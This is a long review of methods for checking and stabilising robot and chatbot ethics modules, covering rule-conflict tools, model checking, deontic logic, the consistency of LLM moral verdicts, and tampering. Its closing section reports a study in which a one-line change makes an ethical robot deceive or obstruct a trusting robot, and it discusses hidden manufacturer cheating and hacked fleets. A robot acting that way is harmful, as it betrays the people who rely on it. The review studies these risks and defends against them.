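Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine systems, including care robots, a drone that looks for tree diseases, an emergency-department triage system and software that checks data-processing agreements. The 233 rules seem to be the ones that eight people from law, philosophy, engineering and other fields had found slow to write. Each team combined technical and non-technical people. The teams first reviewed their rules by hand, then met the tool's developers to go through each reported fault, and repaired the real ones.

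The abstract gives a total of 62 issues, but the detailed counts add up to 68: 38 insufficiencies, 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies and 2 cases of over-restriction. The teams also dismissed 6 reported concerns as spurious, and the 62 may come from subtracting these from a total that already excluded them. Kolyakov and colleagues give 40 issues for 233 rules. Every system had at least one real fault after a manual review, which matters more than the exact number.

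The situational conflicts are the most impressive result, since each depended on a combination of only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in its system, which few people would find by reading the rules. The analysis took less than a minute per system on an ordinary laptop. For the dressing robot, which had 31 rules and 39 exceptions, the tool found one situational conflict and one real insufficiency.

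The teams added a rule in 60% of the repairs, refined an existing rule in 23%, deleted one in 10% and merged rules in 7%. This fits the large number of insufficiencies, which usually mean that a rule is missing. But the tool found these gaps only because someone had written down what the system shouldn't do, and the teams had to discuss whether a gap mattered. One team had to work out whether it was bad for a health monitor to let patients disconnect their own sensors.

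All eight rule writers were also co-authors of the paper. The researchers kept them apart from the people who built the tool, which helps, but they were not typical users. The rule writers said using the tool from the start would have saved them at least 10 hours of manual review, and asked for suggestions on repairing the faults.

### Language models that supply meaning and repairs

LEGOS-SLEEC doesn't account for what the names in a rule mean. If one rule requires OpenCurtain and another requires CloseCurtain at the same moment, it treats them as unrelated events and reports no conflict. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to suggest how the names are related, for example that two events can't happen together or that one measure implies another. Its method, RAINCOAT, removes suggestions that contradict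 each other, and the rule writers judge the rest.

For the same nine systems, the model suggested 103 relations, and the writers accepted 53. With these added, LEGOS-SLEEC found 13 new issues (seven redundancies and six vacuous conflicts), all of which the writers considered real. The earlier study had found no vacuous conflicts and had confirmed this with a second tool. Its proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that the names were unrelated.

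In another experiment, a lawyer and a doctor used a structured method without automated checks to write 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia. RAINCOAT later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist who used the full method for the same robot ended up with 26 rules and no remaining faults, but took at least twice as long. Each condition had only one pair, so some of the difference may come from the people, but 57 interacting rules are too many to check by eye.

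RAINCOAT leaves repairs to people. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which uses a language model to propose them. SLEEC-LLM works with an older checker that reports a conflict as a string of events and clock ticks. For one pair of rules about a fallen user, the string contains a fall, an emergency level of 1 and a series of ticks. The conflict is that one rule requires the robot to call for help within two minutes, while the other forbids this for minor emergencies. The language model receives the string, the rules and a description of the robot, then explains the conflict in ordinary language and suggests two repairs.

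Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to correct faults that the researchers had planted in sets of four rules.

| System | Help from the language model | Resolved | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care robot | Yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| Home-care robot | No | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 6 |
| Forest drone | Yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
| Forest drone | No | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 8 |

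Both groups used the language model on one system and then worked without it on the other, so practice should have favoured the unaided attempts, though the participants may also have been tired by then. They found the explanations helpful but encountered some syntax errors in the suggested rules.

The study counted a fault as resolved when the checker stopped reporting it, which is weak evidence that the repair was a good one. The model may propose removing a rule, and deleting the privacy rule would remove every conflict between privacy and a user's requests. The older checker looks only for conflicts and redundancies, so it wouldn't detect that the privacy rule was missing. After accepting a repair, people should at least rerun the insufficiency check with all their original concerns.

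### A robot, two people and a hole

Even if a rule set is consistent, the module's software may not follow it. Model checking is one way to find out whether it does. A model checker searches every possible run of a program or model for one that violates a stated property, whereas a test covers only the runs that someone tries.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied this to an early version of the Bristol ethical layer. In the original experiments, small wheeled robots stood in for people, and the robot with the layer could divert them from a hole by getting in their way. It always succeeded with one person. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

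A model checker needs a finite number of situations, so the researchers replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could move in a straight line to any square in one step. Each of the two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The researchers also rewrote the layer as a short program that keeps the actions predicted to harm people least and, among these, the ones predicted to harm the robot least. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

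Verification proved that the robot always reached its goal, but not that nobody ever fell into the hole, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person it needed to reach. It did prove a weaker property: whenever the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that this person has fallen in.

A calculation with a second model checker, which handles probabilities, showed that one of the two people still fell into the hole about 72% of the time. The robot always began by moving to the same far corner, and from there the hole blocked its path to that person. The property held because it applies only when there is a safe path. It also held partly by luck. When both people headed for the hole at once, the hole always blocked the way to one of them in this grid, so the robot never had to choose between them. Dennis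 and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random between equally good squares.

They then checked the decision-making program without any grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which might lead to any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a collision for a person or a collision for the robot. The model checker covered all 65,536 cases. The program chose an action that it expected to put a person in the hole only when it expected every other action to do the same. It chose an action that it expected to put the robot in the hole only when it expected every alternative to put a person or the robot in the hole or cause a collision for a person.

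This second proof is more useful for a pluggable module because it doesn't depend on one room. A similar proof for a dressing robot could establish that the module never picks an action that the simulator predicts will expose the user, unless every available action is predicted to do so. But the proof assumes that the simulator's predictions are correct. If the simulator leaves out the view from the building opposite, the module will open the curtains.

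Dennis and colleagues list other limits. The simulator simulates only one action ahead, so the module can't detect that a harmless step will leave the robot with only bad options. The program also treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, which they consider too simple for a home, where privacy may conflict with the need to report something. And because people always come first, the robot would have to destroy itself to spare someone a minor inconvenience.

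### Choosing the least unethical plan

An ordered ethical policy ranks principles by how bad it is to violate them, and the agent uses this ranking to compare whole plans. ETHAN, the system for unmanned aircraft, works this way. A dressing robot's policy might rank leaving the user in physical danger as the worst violation, followed by exposing them and then ignoring a request. If an undressed user asks for more light, the robot turns on a lamp, which violates none of these principles. If the lamp is broken, the robot keeps the curtains closed, because ignoring a request is less serious than exposing the user.

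Dennis and colleagues describe earlier proofs about an autonomous vehicle with such a policy. Like the proof for ETHAN, these proofs guarantee that the agent chooses the least unethical plan it has. They therefore cover situations where every option is bad, in which a set of SLEEC rules may contradict itself. The agent can always choose a plan as long as the planner supplies at least one.

The proofs don't depend on which principle comes first. If a programmer mistakenly ranked ignoring a request as worse than exposing the user, the agent would open the curtains whenever an undressed user asked, and it would still be choosing the least unethical plan under its own policy.

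### Trying out a logic before using it

The checks so far take the meaning of "must" for granted, and this can cause trouble when a rule says what to do after a violation. Suppose a carer gives the robot the following instructions and the robot then makes a mistake:

1. The robot ought not to expose the user.
2. It ought to be the case that if the robot doesn't expose the user, it doesn't apologise.
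3. If the robot exposes the user, it ought to apologise.
4. The robot has exposed the user.

These sentences are sensible. But in standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, sentences 1 and 2 imply that the robot ought not to apologise, while 3 and 4 imply that it ought to. These conclusions contradict each other in this logic. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a reasoner using it could also conclude that the robot ought to open the curtains again.

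SLEEC has a related weakness. Its "otherwise" can follow a required action but not a ban, so an engineer has to write the remedy for a broken ban as a separate rule, such as "when the curtains open on an undressed user, close them within a minute". LEGOS-SLEEC checks only traces in which the robot has obeyed all its rules so far. If the other rules fully forbid that opening, none of these traces triggers the remedy, and the tool reports it as a vacuous conflict.

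*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a method that can find such problems early. Engineers use it to design an ethical reasoner that judges a planner's proposed actions before the robot carries them out. The work has three layers: a logic of obligation, an ethical or legal theory written in that logic, and concrete examples. If an example gives an absurd result, the engineer can change the theory or replace the logic.

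Replacing the logic is usually a lot of work, because each logic needs its own theorem-proving software. LogiKEy avoids this by defining every logic within higher-order logic, which is very expressive and already has good theorem provers. "It ought to be that p" is defined as a statement about which possible situations are ideal and whether p is true in them. An engineer who wants a different notion of obligation changes this definition and reruns the same examples.

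For the apology, the engineer might try a logic with conditional obligations, such as Åqvist's system E. In this system, "given p, it ought to be that q" means that q is true in all the best situations in which p is true. Suppose the best situation has no exposure and no apology, exposure with an apology is worse, and exposure without an apology is worst. The robot then ought not to expose the user, and given that it has, it ought to apologise. Both statements are true, so they do not contradict each other. A theorem prover can search a larger rule set for contradictions, while a program called a model finder looks for a situation in which all the rules hold together.

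Benzmüller and colleagues tested the method on part of the EU's data protection law and on a theory by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. No program can decide every question in higher-order logic, so a prover may run without ever reaching an answer, but they found that this often wasn't a problem. Lawyers and nurses could not use LogiKEy as they use LEGOS-SLEEC, since choosing and encoding a logic takes training. The method suits people who design an ethics module better than those who write rules for a particular home. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) also uses LogiKEy to verify a language model's reasoning, treating each logic as an exchangeable module.

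### What a proof leaves out

All these proofs take the robot's facts about the world as given. A model checker treats "undressed" as either true or false, and the proof doesn't cover how well a camera can tell. Engineers could add sensor errors to the model, for instance by making the clothing reading wrong 5% of the time. A probabilistic model checker would then calculate how often the robot exposes someone, rather than prove that it never does. The result would depend on a measured error rate, probably from other homes and other people's clothes.

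A proof also can't show that the rules are wise. The curtain rule does equally well in the conflict checks whichever of its two exceptions comes last, and a module can follow either version without error. The insufficiency check flags whichever version allows something that people have listed as a concern, so people must first decide whether exposing a distressed user is worse than refusing them.

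## Why consistent verdicts across scenarios are hard to get

A rule set can pass every check for conflicts and still treat similar cases differently. For example, a rule against fulfilling requests to open the curtains while the user is undressed doesn't stop the robot from opening the bedroom door when visitors are in the hallway. Both actions let other people see the user undressed, but the module forbids only the first.

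A module is consistent across scenarios if it gives the same verdict in any two cases that are alike in every morally relevant respect, even when the wording of the request or an irrelevant detail differs. People have to decide what counts as relevant. Most would agree that darkness outside matters to the curtain case and that the colour of the curtains doesn't, but they may disagree about the user's age. Nobody can test a module for consistency until someone has settled such questions for at least some cases.

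Consistency is also only a modest achievement, since a robot that refuses every request is perfectly consistent.

### Each repair opens the next gap

The therapy chatbot in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* starts with a rule to protect sensitive information and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's wishes. These rules are sensible, but they cause problems as new cases arrive.

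A patient writes to a chatbot that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so the privacy rule applies. The wish rule doesn't, because the patient hasn't asked for anything. The chatbot may therefore only take actions that protect the location, which rules out a useful call to the emergency services because it would reveal where the patient is. The planner does nothing, and the Guard approves because this protects the location.

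A human overseer objects that the chatbot should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. Because reporting wasn't among the permitted types of action, the Moral Module attributes the fault to the rules. It adds a reporting rule with priority over every rule that applied in that case, which in this example was only the privacy rule.

The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. Now all three rules apply. Reporting has priority over privacy, but nobody has ranked reporting against following the patient's wishes, because the wish rule played no part in the case that led to the repair. The planner therefore decides, and in the paper's example it calls for help because this fits its goal of providing good therapy. Another planner might respect the request, so two products with identical rules could respond to the same message in opposite ways.

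The paper's example ends there, but the sequence could continue. Suppose the overseer ranks reporting above the patient's wishes. The chatbot now reports a patient who plans to run on a sprained ankle and asks it to keep quiet. The overseer objects again, and the module adds a rule not to intervene if a foreseeable harm is minor. As before, the new rule gets priority over every rule that applied in that case, including the reporting rule. Later, another patient mentions both a sprained ankle and a planned overdose. The ankle triggers the rule against intervening, which overrides the duty to report the overdose. An engineer could limit the exception to messages in which every foreseeable harm is minor, but only after thinking of a message that mixes minor and serious harms.

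Even the original two rules have a gap. If a patient asks for another patient's address, the chatbot may reveal it, because the request counts as a wish and wishes have priority over privacy.

GRACE's designers expect that a reason that counts in one setting will usually count in new ones, and that new exceptions extend a set of rules without undermining it. This seems right, since the privacy rule still works after all these repairs when nobody is in danger. But they haven't shown that exceptions become rarer over time. Most of the 465 pairs among the dressing robot's 31 rules will never conflict, but an objection leads to a ranking only of rules that happened to apply together.

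### Hidden exchange rates

Scoring outcomes with numbers avoids missing priorities, because any two scores can be compared. But the scores also determine trade-offs that nobody considered. Kolker and colleagues describe a scale on which an injury counts −10 and a death −100. Ten injuries then equal one death, which doesn't match most people's intuitions. A robot using this scale would let one person die to prevent eleven injuries. It would also treat a guaranteed injury as equal to a 10% risk of death.

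Whoever chose these numbers may have been thinking only of accidents with a single victim and wanted death to count as much worse than injury. Changing the score for a death to −1,000 only raises the exchange rate to a hundred injuries per death. Ranking deaths strictly above injuries removes the exchange rate, but then even the slightest risk of death outweighs any number of injuries.

A less obvious example comes from Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, who simulated a robot that reminds older people to take their medicine. Their software scores how each action affects the resident's autonomy:

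| Action | Autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Obey the resident | 1 |
| Only record that the resident missed a dose | 0.5 |
| Remind the resident again, for the *f*th time | −0.1 × *f* |
| Disobey the resident or alert a care worker | −0.7 |
| Physically restrain the resident | −1 |

By this formula, the seventh follow-up is as bad for autonomy as alerting a care worker, and the tenth is as bad as physically restraining the resident. Each line looks reasonable on its own, and it makes sense that repeated reminders become more intrusive. The simulations were too short to include ten follow-ups, so these comparisons didn't affect the results, but they could matter in a real home, where a forgetful resident might need ten reminders in an afternoon.

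### Fuzzy conditions that end in a sharp cut-off

A threshold can also lead to different verdicts in two almost identical cases. If the robot counts a user as highly distressed above a certain pulse, one extra heartbeat per minute can determine whether it opens the curtains. The fuzzy distress score in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* is meant to address this problem.

A slightly higher pulse raises the score only slightly. But the robot compares the score with a fixed cut-off, so an undressed user with a score of 0.60 keeps their privacy, and one with a score of 0.61 doesn't.

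The choice of 0.6 is also questionable. The score is a weighted average in which medium distress counts as 0.5 and high distress as 0.8. If the user's readings fit only these two levels, with strengths M and H, the score is

```
(0.5 × M + 0.8 × H) / (M + H)
```

The paper argues that high distress dominates when the score is above 0.6. By this formula, however, high distress (H) and medium distress (M) are equally strong at 0.65, and the score passes 0.6 as soon as H is more than half of M. At the worked example's score of 0.635, H is only about 82% of M, so the robot would expose a user whose readings fit medium distress better than high distress.

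Fuzzy scores would be more useful if the response could vary too. The robot could open the curtains partway, or ask the user or a carer whenever the score is between 0.5 and 0.7. The cut-offs at 0.5 and 0.7 would remain, but a small error near either one would only mean an unnecessary question or a missed chance to ask. The band would also stop the robot from reversing its decision whenever the user's pulse rises or falls a little.

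### When the context changes the principle

Two cases can look alike but deserve different verdicts because their settings differ. In a private bedroom, the user's wishes may decide whether the curtains should be open. In a shared hospital room, opening the curtain between two beds also exposes the person in the other bed. If someone has collapsed, paramedics may need the curtains open for light, even if someone is undressed.

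Dennis, Bentzen, Lindner and Fisher (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, propose attaching a condition to each context-dependent part of a rule set or model of values. The robot keeps track of its context and activates the parts whose conditions are true. Engineers can then use a model checker to verify that values the stakeholders consider essential hold in every context. The researchers implemented this with a framework for model checking software agents and HERA, the library that evaluates actions by several moral principles.

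This makes the reason for a difference explicit. A hospital can see that the robot is stricter about curtains because it is in a shared room, and can dispute that reason. But the robot may still misclassify a room, for instance when a neighbour is visiting a private bedroom. Contexts can also overlap, as when someone collapses in a shared room, so the designers have to decide which takes precedence. The proof covers only the contexts the designers have listed.

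### A care robot with an adjustable character

Norms also differ between places of the same kind. One care home may want its robot to respect a resident's decision to skip a painkiller, while another may want to know about every missed dose. Writing separate rules for each home would take a lot of work. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that adapting a rule-based self-driving car to one region takes nearly 200 rules, ordered in several different ways.

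They instead give the robot an adjustable character made up of three numbers: how much it values autonomy, how much it values well-being, and how much risk it accepts. The robot normally follows two rules. It must obey the resident, and it must alert a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. It may break a rule only if doing so fits its character and has support from similar cases, which an elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience judged in advance.

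The researchers tested four characters in six versions of one dilemma. In each, a resident keeps postponing a medicine reminder, then acknowledging it without taking the medicine. The versions differ in the medicine's importance, which is low (such as a painkiller), medium (blood pressure tablets) or high (insulin), and in how many doses the resident has already missed (none or two).

| Importance | Doses already missed | Values autonomy, avoids risk | Values autonomy, accepts risk | Moderate | Values well-being, accepts risk |
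|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | Keeps reminding | Records it after two follow-ups | Records it after two follow-ups | Alerts after one follow-up |
| Medium | 0 | Alerts after two follow-ups | Alerts after two follow-ups | Alerts after two follow-ups | Alerts at once |
| High | 0 | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |
| Low | 2 | Keeps reminding | Records it after one follow-up | Keeps reminding | Alerts at once |
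| Medium | 2 | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |
| High | 2 | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |

The character made no difference in half of the cases, because the practitioner's judgements supported the rule about alerting a care worker. This is a sensible safeguard, since a care home shouldn't be able to make a robot ignore missed insulin by changing a setting. The characters differed most over the painkiller, where there is more room for reasonable disagreement.

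Two ethicists rated each behaviour from 1 to 5, taking into account the robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion. Of the 48 ratings, 47 were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for the moderate robot, which kept reminding a resident who had already missed two doses of a minor medicine. But the ratings partly measure whether the robot acted in character. When a resident missed two doses of blood pressure tablets, all four robots immediately alerted a care worker. One ethicist gave the two autonomy-focused robots a 3 and the well-being-focused robot a 5, explaining that an autonomy-focused robot should have respected the resident's choice, even against the practitioner's advice. The robots' consistency therefore depends on whether one compares each robot with its own character or with the other robots.

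The three numbers also limit which behaviours a care home can choose. If no earlier doses were missed, no setting makes the robot send an immediate alert about the painkiller but only record the missed blood pressure tablets after two follow-ups. A setting that prioritises well-being enough to trigger an alert over the painkiller will produce at least as strong a response for the more important medicine. Ramanayake and Nallur list this as a limitation, but it is also an advantage, because it prevents a combination that few care homes could justify. If a home did have a good reason, such as a resident who hides severe pain, the robot would need that reason as an additional fact.

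### How often language models change their verdicts

A language model used as a judge has no written cut-offs to inspect, so researchers change a case in ways that shouldn't matter and count how often the verdict changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One language model rewrote the stories, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B decided who was at fault. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and found that all preserved the moral conflict.

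| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the model judged the same story again) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different location or one sentence fewer | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| A different point of view, such as third person instead of first | 24.3% |
| Same story, but the model explains before it gives its verdict | 22.8% |
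| Same story, with the instructions in a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| Same story, with no instructions or fixed set of answers | 55.0% |

Small edits changed the verdicts no more than asking the same question again did. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, even though the conflict stayed the same. The effect of persuasive remarks is harder to interpret, because other people's opinions may be real evidence. The last three rows come from a smaller sample of 100 stories, and all four models judged each story.

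A robot normally uses the same prompt every day, so the order of the instructions wouldn't make its verdicts vary from day to day. But a supplier who rearranges the prompt could change the module's ethics without changing any rules. Wording also matters if one robot's software reports "I see the user sitting on the bed" and another's reports "the user is sitting on the bed". But the figures probably overstate the problem for a robot, because the models could choose between five answers, which leaves more room for change than "allowed" or "forbidden", and because personal conflicts on Reddit are often ambiguous.

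Newer models did better on a much smaller test. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten scenarios, each worded two ways. Every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict for both wordings in at least nine of the ten scenarios, whether or not it reasoned before answering. With only ten pairs, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points. Madur also wrote the scenarios alone, and no panel of ethicists checked that the two wordings meant the same thing.

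The same test varied personal details such as nationality, religion and age. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three of ten sets without reasoning, and in one of ten with it. In a care robot, this kind of inconsistency would be more serious than one caused by a synonym, because the robot could give some residents less privacy than others.

The order of the options can affect the verdict too. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as physically harming someone or betraying a group. The wrongs violated seven moral principles at six levels of severity, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders. They then checked whether each model's choices fitted a single ranking. If a model considers exposure worse than refusal, refusal worse than delay, and delay worse than exposure,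 no single ranking fits its choices.

Only 36 of the 60 sets of choices fitted a ranking even loosely. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the way in which the choices failed to form one. This count overstates the inconsistency, because one changed answer can be enough to alter a ranking of seven principles. Some changes were drastic, however. In one set, Grok rated physical harm as the worst violation, but after the reversal it rated it as the second least bad. The models answered without reasoning first, so these results may not apply to a module that reasons before answering.

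When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the answers, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation, but none of the individual sets of answers matched its model's average. A supplier could therefore truthfully report sensible average values for a module that judges individual cases erratically.

Training can make verdicts more stable without making them better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small Google model write arguments about dilemmas, compare their quality and learn from its own comparisons. Afterwards, reversing the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous scenarios, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy in identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it was still about as likely to side with whoever told the story, even when the researchers retold the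 same conflict from the other side. A robot that helps people dress might have the same weakness, giving the same verdict regardless of the order of the options but still siding with whoever last described the situation to it.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People who share a robot may be unable to agree on a ranking even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Suppose an undressed user, her daughter and a nurse rank three ways to brighten the room:

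| Person | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Open the curtains | Turn on a lamp | Get dressed first |
| Daughter | Turn on a lamp | Get dressed first | Open the curtains |
| Nurse | Get dressed first | Open the curtains | Turn on a lamp |

Two of the three prefer the curtains to the lamp, two prefer the lamp to getting dressed first, and two prefer getting dressed first to the curtains. A module that followed the majority could not rank the options consistently, because for each option a majority prefers another.

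The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, the combined ranking does too.
- The combined order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
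- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The theorem also applies to moral theories if each one supplies only a ranking. A module that always follows its highest-ranked theory and uses the others only to break ties avoids circular rankings by giving up the last condition.

For a narrow task, giving up a condition may be acceptable. The curtains are in the user's own bedroom, so there is a good case for letting her preferences decide. The care home can also avoid circular majority preferences by asking how far to open the curtains, provided each person likes a position less the further it is from their favourite. With three people, the middle favourite then beats every other position in a majority vote.

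Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people and different levels of well-being. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of such outcomes can satisfy certain sets of conditions, even though each condition seems hard to reject. Eckersley concludes that AI systems shouldn't use a single exact objective for high-stakes decisions about human lives. He suggests objectives that leave some outcomes unranked or express uncertainty about the ranking.

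A dressing robot doesn't decide how many people will exist, so the results from population ethics don't prevent it from treating its user consistently. They matter more for a system that plans national health policy. Arrow's theorem, however, means that no supplier can truthfully promise a module that combines any set of people's rankings, on any question, and always meets all three conditions.

### Narrow tasks, undecided cases and test scenarios

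The simplest way to make a module more consistent is to limit what it judges. A module that handles only curtains and clothing can have a written answer for every combination of facts it considers. If the robot later learns to open doors or show the user to relatives on a video call, its designers have to consider again, for each new ability, whether the user could be exposed. They could reduce this repetition by writing a single rule about exposure, but the robot would then need to predict who can see the user.

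A module can also answer "undecided" and hand the case to a person. GRACE's chatbot could do this when the reporting rule and the wish rule conflict, if someone is available quickly enough to help the patient. With a language model, the robot could ask for the verdict several times, with the options in different orders, and call a person if the answers differ. Some evidence supports this approach. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that stories on which a model's verdicts varied were also more likely to get a different verdict after a rewrite. However, the extra calls take time, and a model can be consistently wrong.

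Too many undecided cases would make the robot useless. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave their untrained model four worked examples, reversing the options changed only 2.1% of its verdicts on ambiguous scenarios. But the model also classified 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios as impossible to resolve, up from 5. Handing undecided cases to a person doesn't guarantee consistency either, because people are also sensitive to wording and order, and two members of a support team may give different answers.

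Engineers can keep a regression suite, a set of test cases they rerun after every change. For the chatbot, the suite would contain the message about the park, the version with the request not to intervene, and the sprained ankle. Each repair would then have to preserve the earlier verdicts. The suite wouldn't reveal the problem with the overdose until someone added a message that mentioned both harms.

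Some tests need only a comparison between two cases. Starting with a calm, undressed user who asks the robot to open the curtains in daylight, a suite for the dressing robot might include:

| Change | Verdict should |
|---|---|
| The user says "let some light in" | Still forbid opening the curtains |
| The user has a different religion | Stay the same |
| The prompt lists the lamp before the curtains | Stay the same |
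| The user is fully dressed | Change |
| It is night and the lights are off | Change, if the home accepts this exception |
| The user is highly distressed | Depend on the home's decision about distress |

The last two rows are useful because they force the care home to state its view before it sees the robot's answer.

Existing collections of scenarios can supply ideas, although most weren't designed for robots. Madur's set of 100 scenarios includes 15 trolley problems, 25 cases based on moral foundations such as care and loyalty, 10 pairs of paraphrases, 10 sets of three with different personal details, and 10 current controversies, such as predictive policing. For care robots, the medication dilemma is the closest thing to a common test. Ramanayake and Nallur note that many researchers have used versions of it.

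De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues built a collection of dilemmas from four classic works of literature. A language model found 185 possible conflicts and translated each into a description of the situation and two duties. A logic solver then checked that a character could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 passed. In the curtain example, "open the curtains now" and "don't expose the user" would pass this test if the user is undressed and someone is outside. "Give the user more light" and "don't expose the user" should fail it, because turning on a lamp satisfies both duties. But the solver can account for the lamp only if the translation mentions it, so a person still has to check each dilemma for an action that satisfies both duties.

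## Who can change the module, and what record is kept

If an operator can replace a module's rules, so can a careless technician or an attacker. A harmful rule set can use the same facts and return the same kinds of verdict as a good one, so the module's interface with the robot won't reject it.

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) tested how small a change could make a helpful robot harmful. They imagined a robot that can see through the cups helping someone play a shell game against a swindler. In the laboratory, two marked positions on the floor replaced the cups, and a red Nao robot played the person. It headed for one of the positions but had no information about which was correct. A blue Nao had that information and carried the Bristol group's ethical layer. It could do nothing, walk to either position or point to either. The layer predicted the result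 of each option, assuming that the red robot would go wherever the blue one pointed.

The researchers ran three versions of the program that differed in a single line, which set whose result the layer tried to improve.

| What the layer aimed for | If the red robot headed for the correct position | If it headed for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| The best result for the red robot | Did nothing | Pointed to the correct position, and the red robot switched |
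| The best result for itself | Walked to the correct position and blocked the red robot | Walked to the correct position and let the red robot lose |
| The worst result for the red robot | Pointed to the wrong position, and the red robot switched | Did nothing |

The same predictions helped the robot both prevent a mistake and cause one. Vanderelst and Winfield call this "hardly surprising". The test was easy for the aggressive robot because they had programmed the red robot to trust it. A person would probably stop following the aggressive robot's advice after losing a few times, although someone with dementia might not.

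The dressing robot has a similar weakness. Its module needs data on whether the user is undressed, and anyone who controls the rules could use that data to choose the worst moment to open the curtains. The possible harm depends on what the module is allowed to return. A corrupted governor could approve a request it should refuse, or block a call for help, but it couldn't open the curtains unless the planner proposed it. A corrupted module that can require actions could open them whenever the user undressed.

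Vanderelst and Winfield describe several ways a robot could come to behave unethically. A manufacturer might hide unethical behaviour in its robots for profit, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions. A user or support engineer might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Hackers might alter the ethics of a whole fleet of driverless cars, which the researchers consider the most serious risk. They conclude that such risks raise "serious doubts over the wisdom of embedding ethical decision making" in safety-critical robots. In an earlier version of the paper (2016), they still supported ethical robots and called for laws to prevent their misuse.

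The later conclusion seems too strong for a dressing robot. Without any privacy rule, the robot will open the curtains when an undressed user asks, even if nobody has hacked it. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that hackers can also attack robots that have no ethics module. But they make a fair point that explicit ethics concentrates much of a robot's behaviour in a few rules, which gives an attacker an easy target. That is a good reason to protect the module and limit what it can make the robot do.

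### Locks, signatures and repeated checks

Some protections, such as the stop buttons and force limits on AutoRT's robots, work regardless of the module's output. In the shell game, both robots were still programmed to stop half a metre apart. This prevented collisions but not deception, and it helped the competitive robot, because the red robot stopped when its way was blocked. For the dressing robot, a net curtain that the motor can't move would be a simple and effective limit.

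Vanderelst and Winfield suggest preventing bad settings by hard-coding the ethics, so that neither users nor support engineers can change them. This would remove most of the benefit of a pluggable module. They also suggest encrypting the rules, or having the robot confirm them with a secure server, but they didn't build either safeguard.

If the server doesn't confirm the rules, the robot shuts down in the 2016 version of their paper and continues without explicit ethics in the 2018 version. Neither is acceptable for a dressing robot, which would either leave someone with one arm in a shirt or lose its privacy rule. Returning to the last approved rule set would be safer.

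Digital signatures would suit an ethics module better than encryption alone, because the user's daughter could still read the rules and any alteration would invalidate the signature. Each approved set of rules would also need a version number, so that the care home could undo a bad change. But a signature shows only who approved the rules, not whether they are good, and a thief with the signing key could approve anything. Restricting who may approve changes matters even more with a system like SLEEC@run.time, which accepts new rules while the robot is working.

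Engineers can already re-check a module after each change, but this can take anywhere from less than a minute to several days. LEGOS-SLEEC needs less than a minute for a typical rule set. Bremner and colleagues checked the decision code of their ethical layer against Asimov's three laws. Each proof took less than a minute with two possible tasks, but with three they gave up after a week. They then added assumptions, for example that if one task is safer than a second and the second is safer than a third, the first is safer than the third. Each proof then took between 64 and 76 hours, so an engineer who changed one line would wait almost nine days for all three on the same computer.

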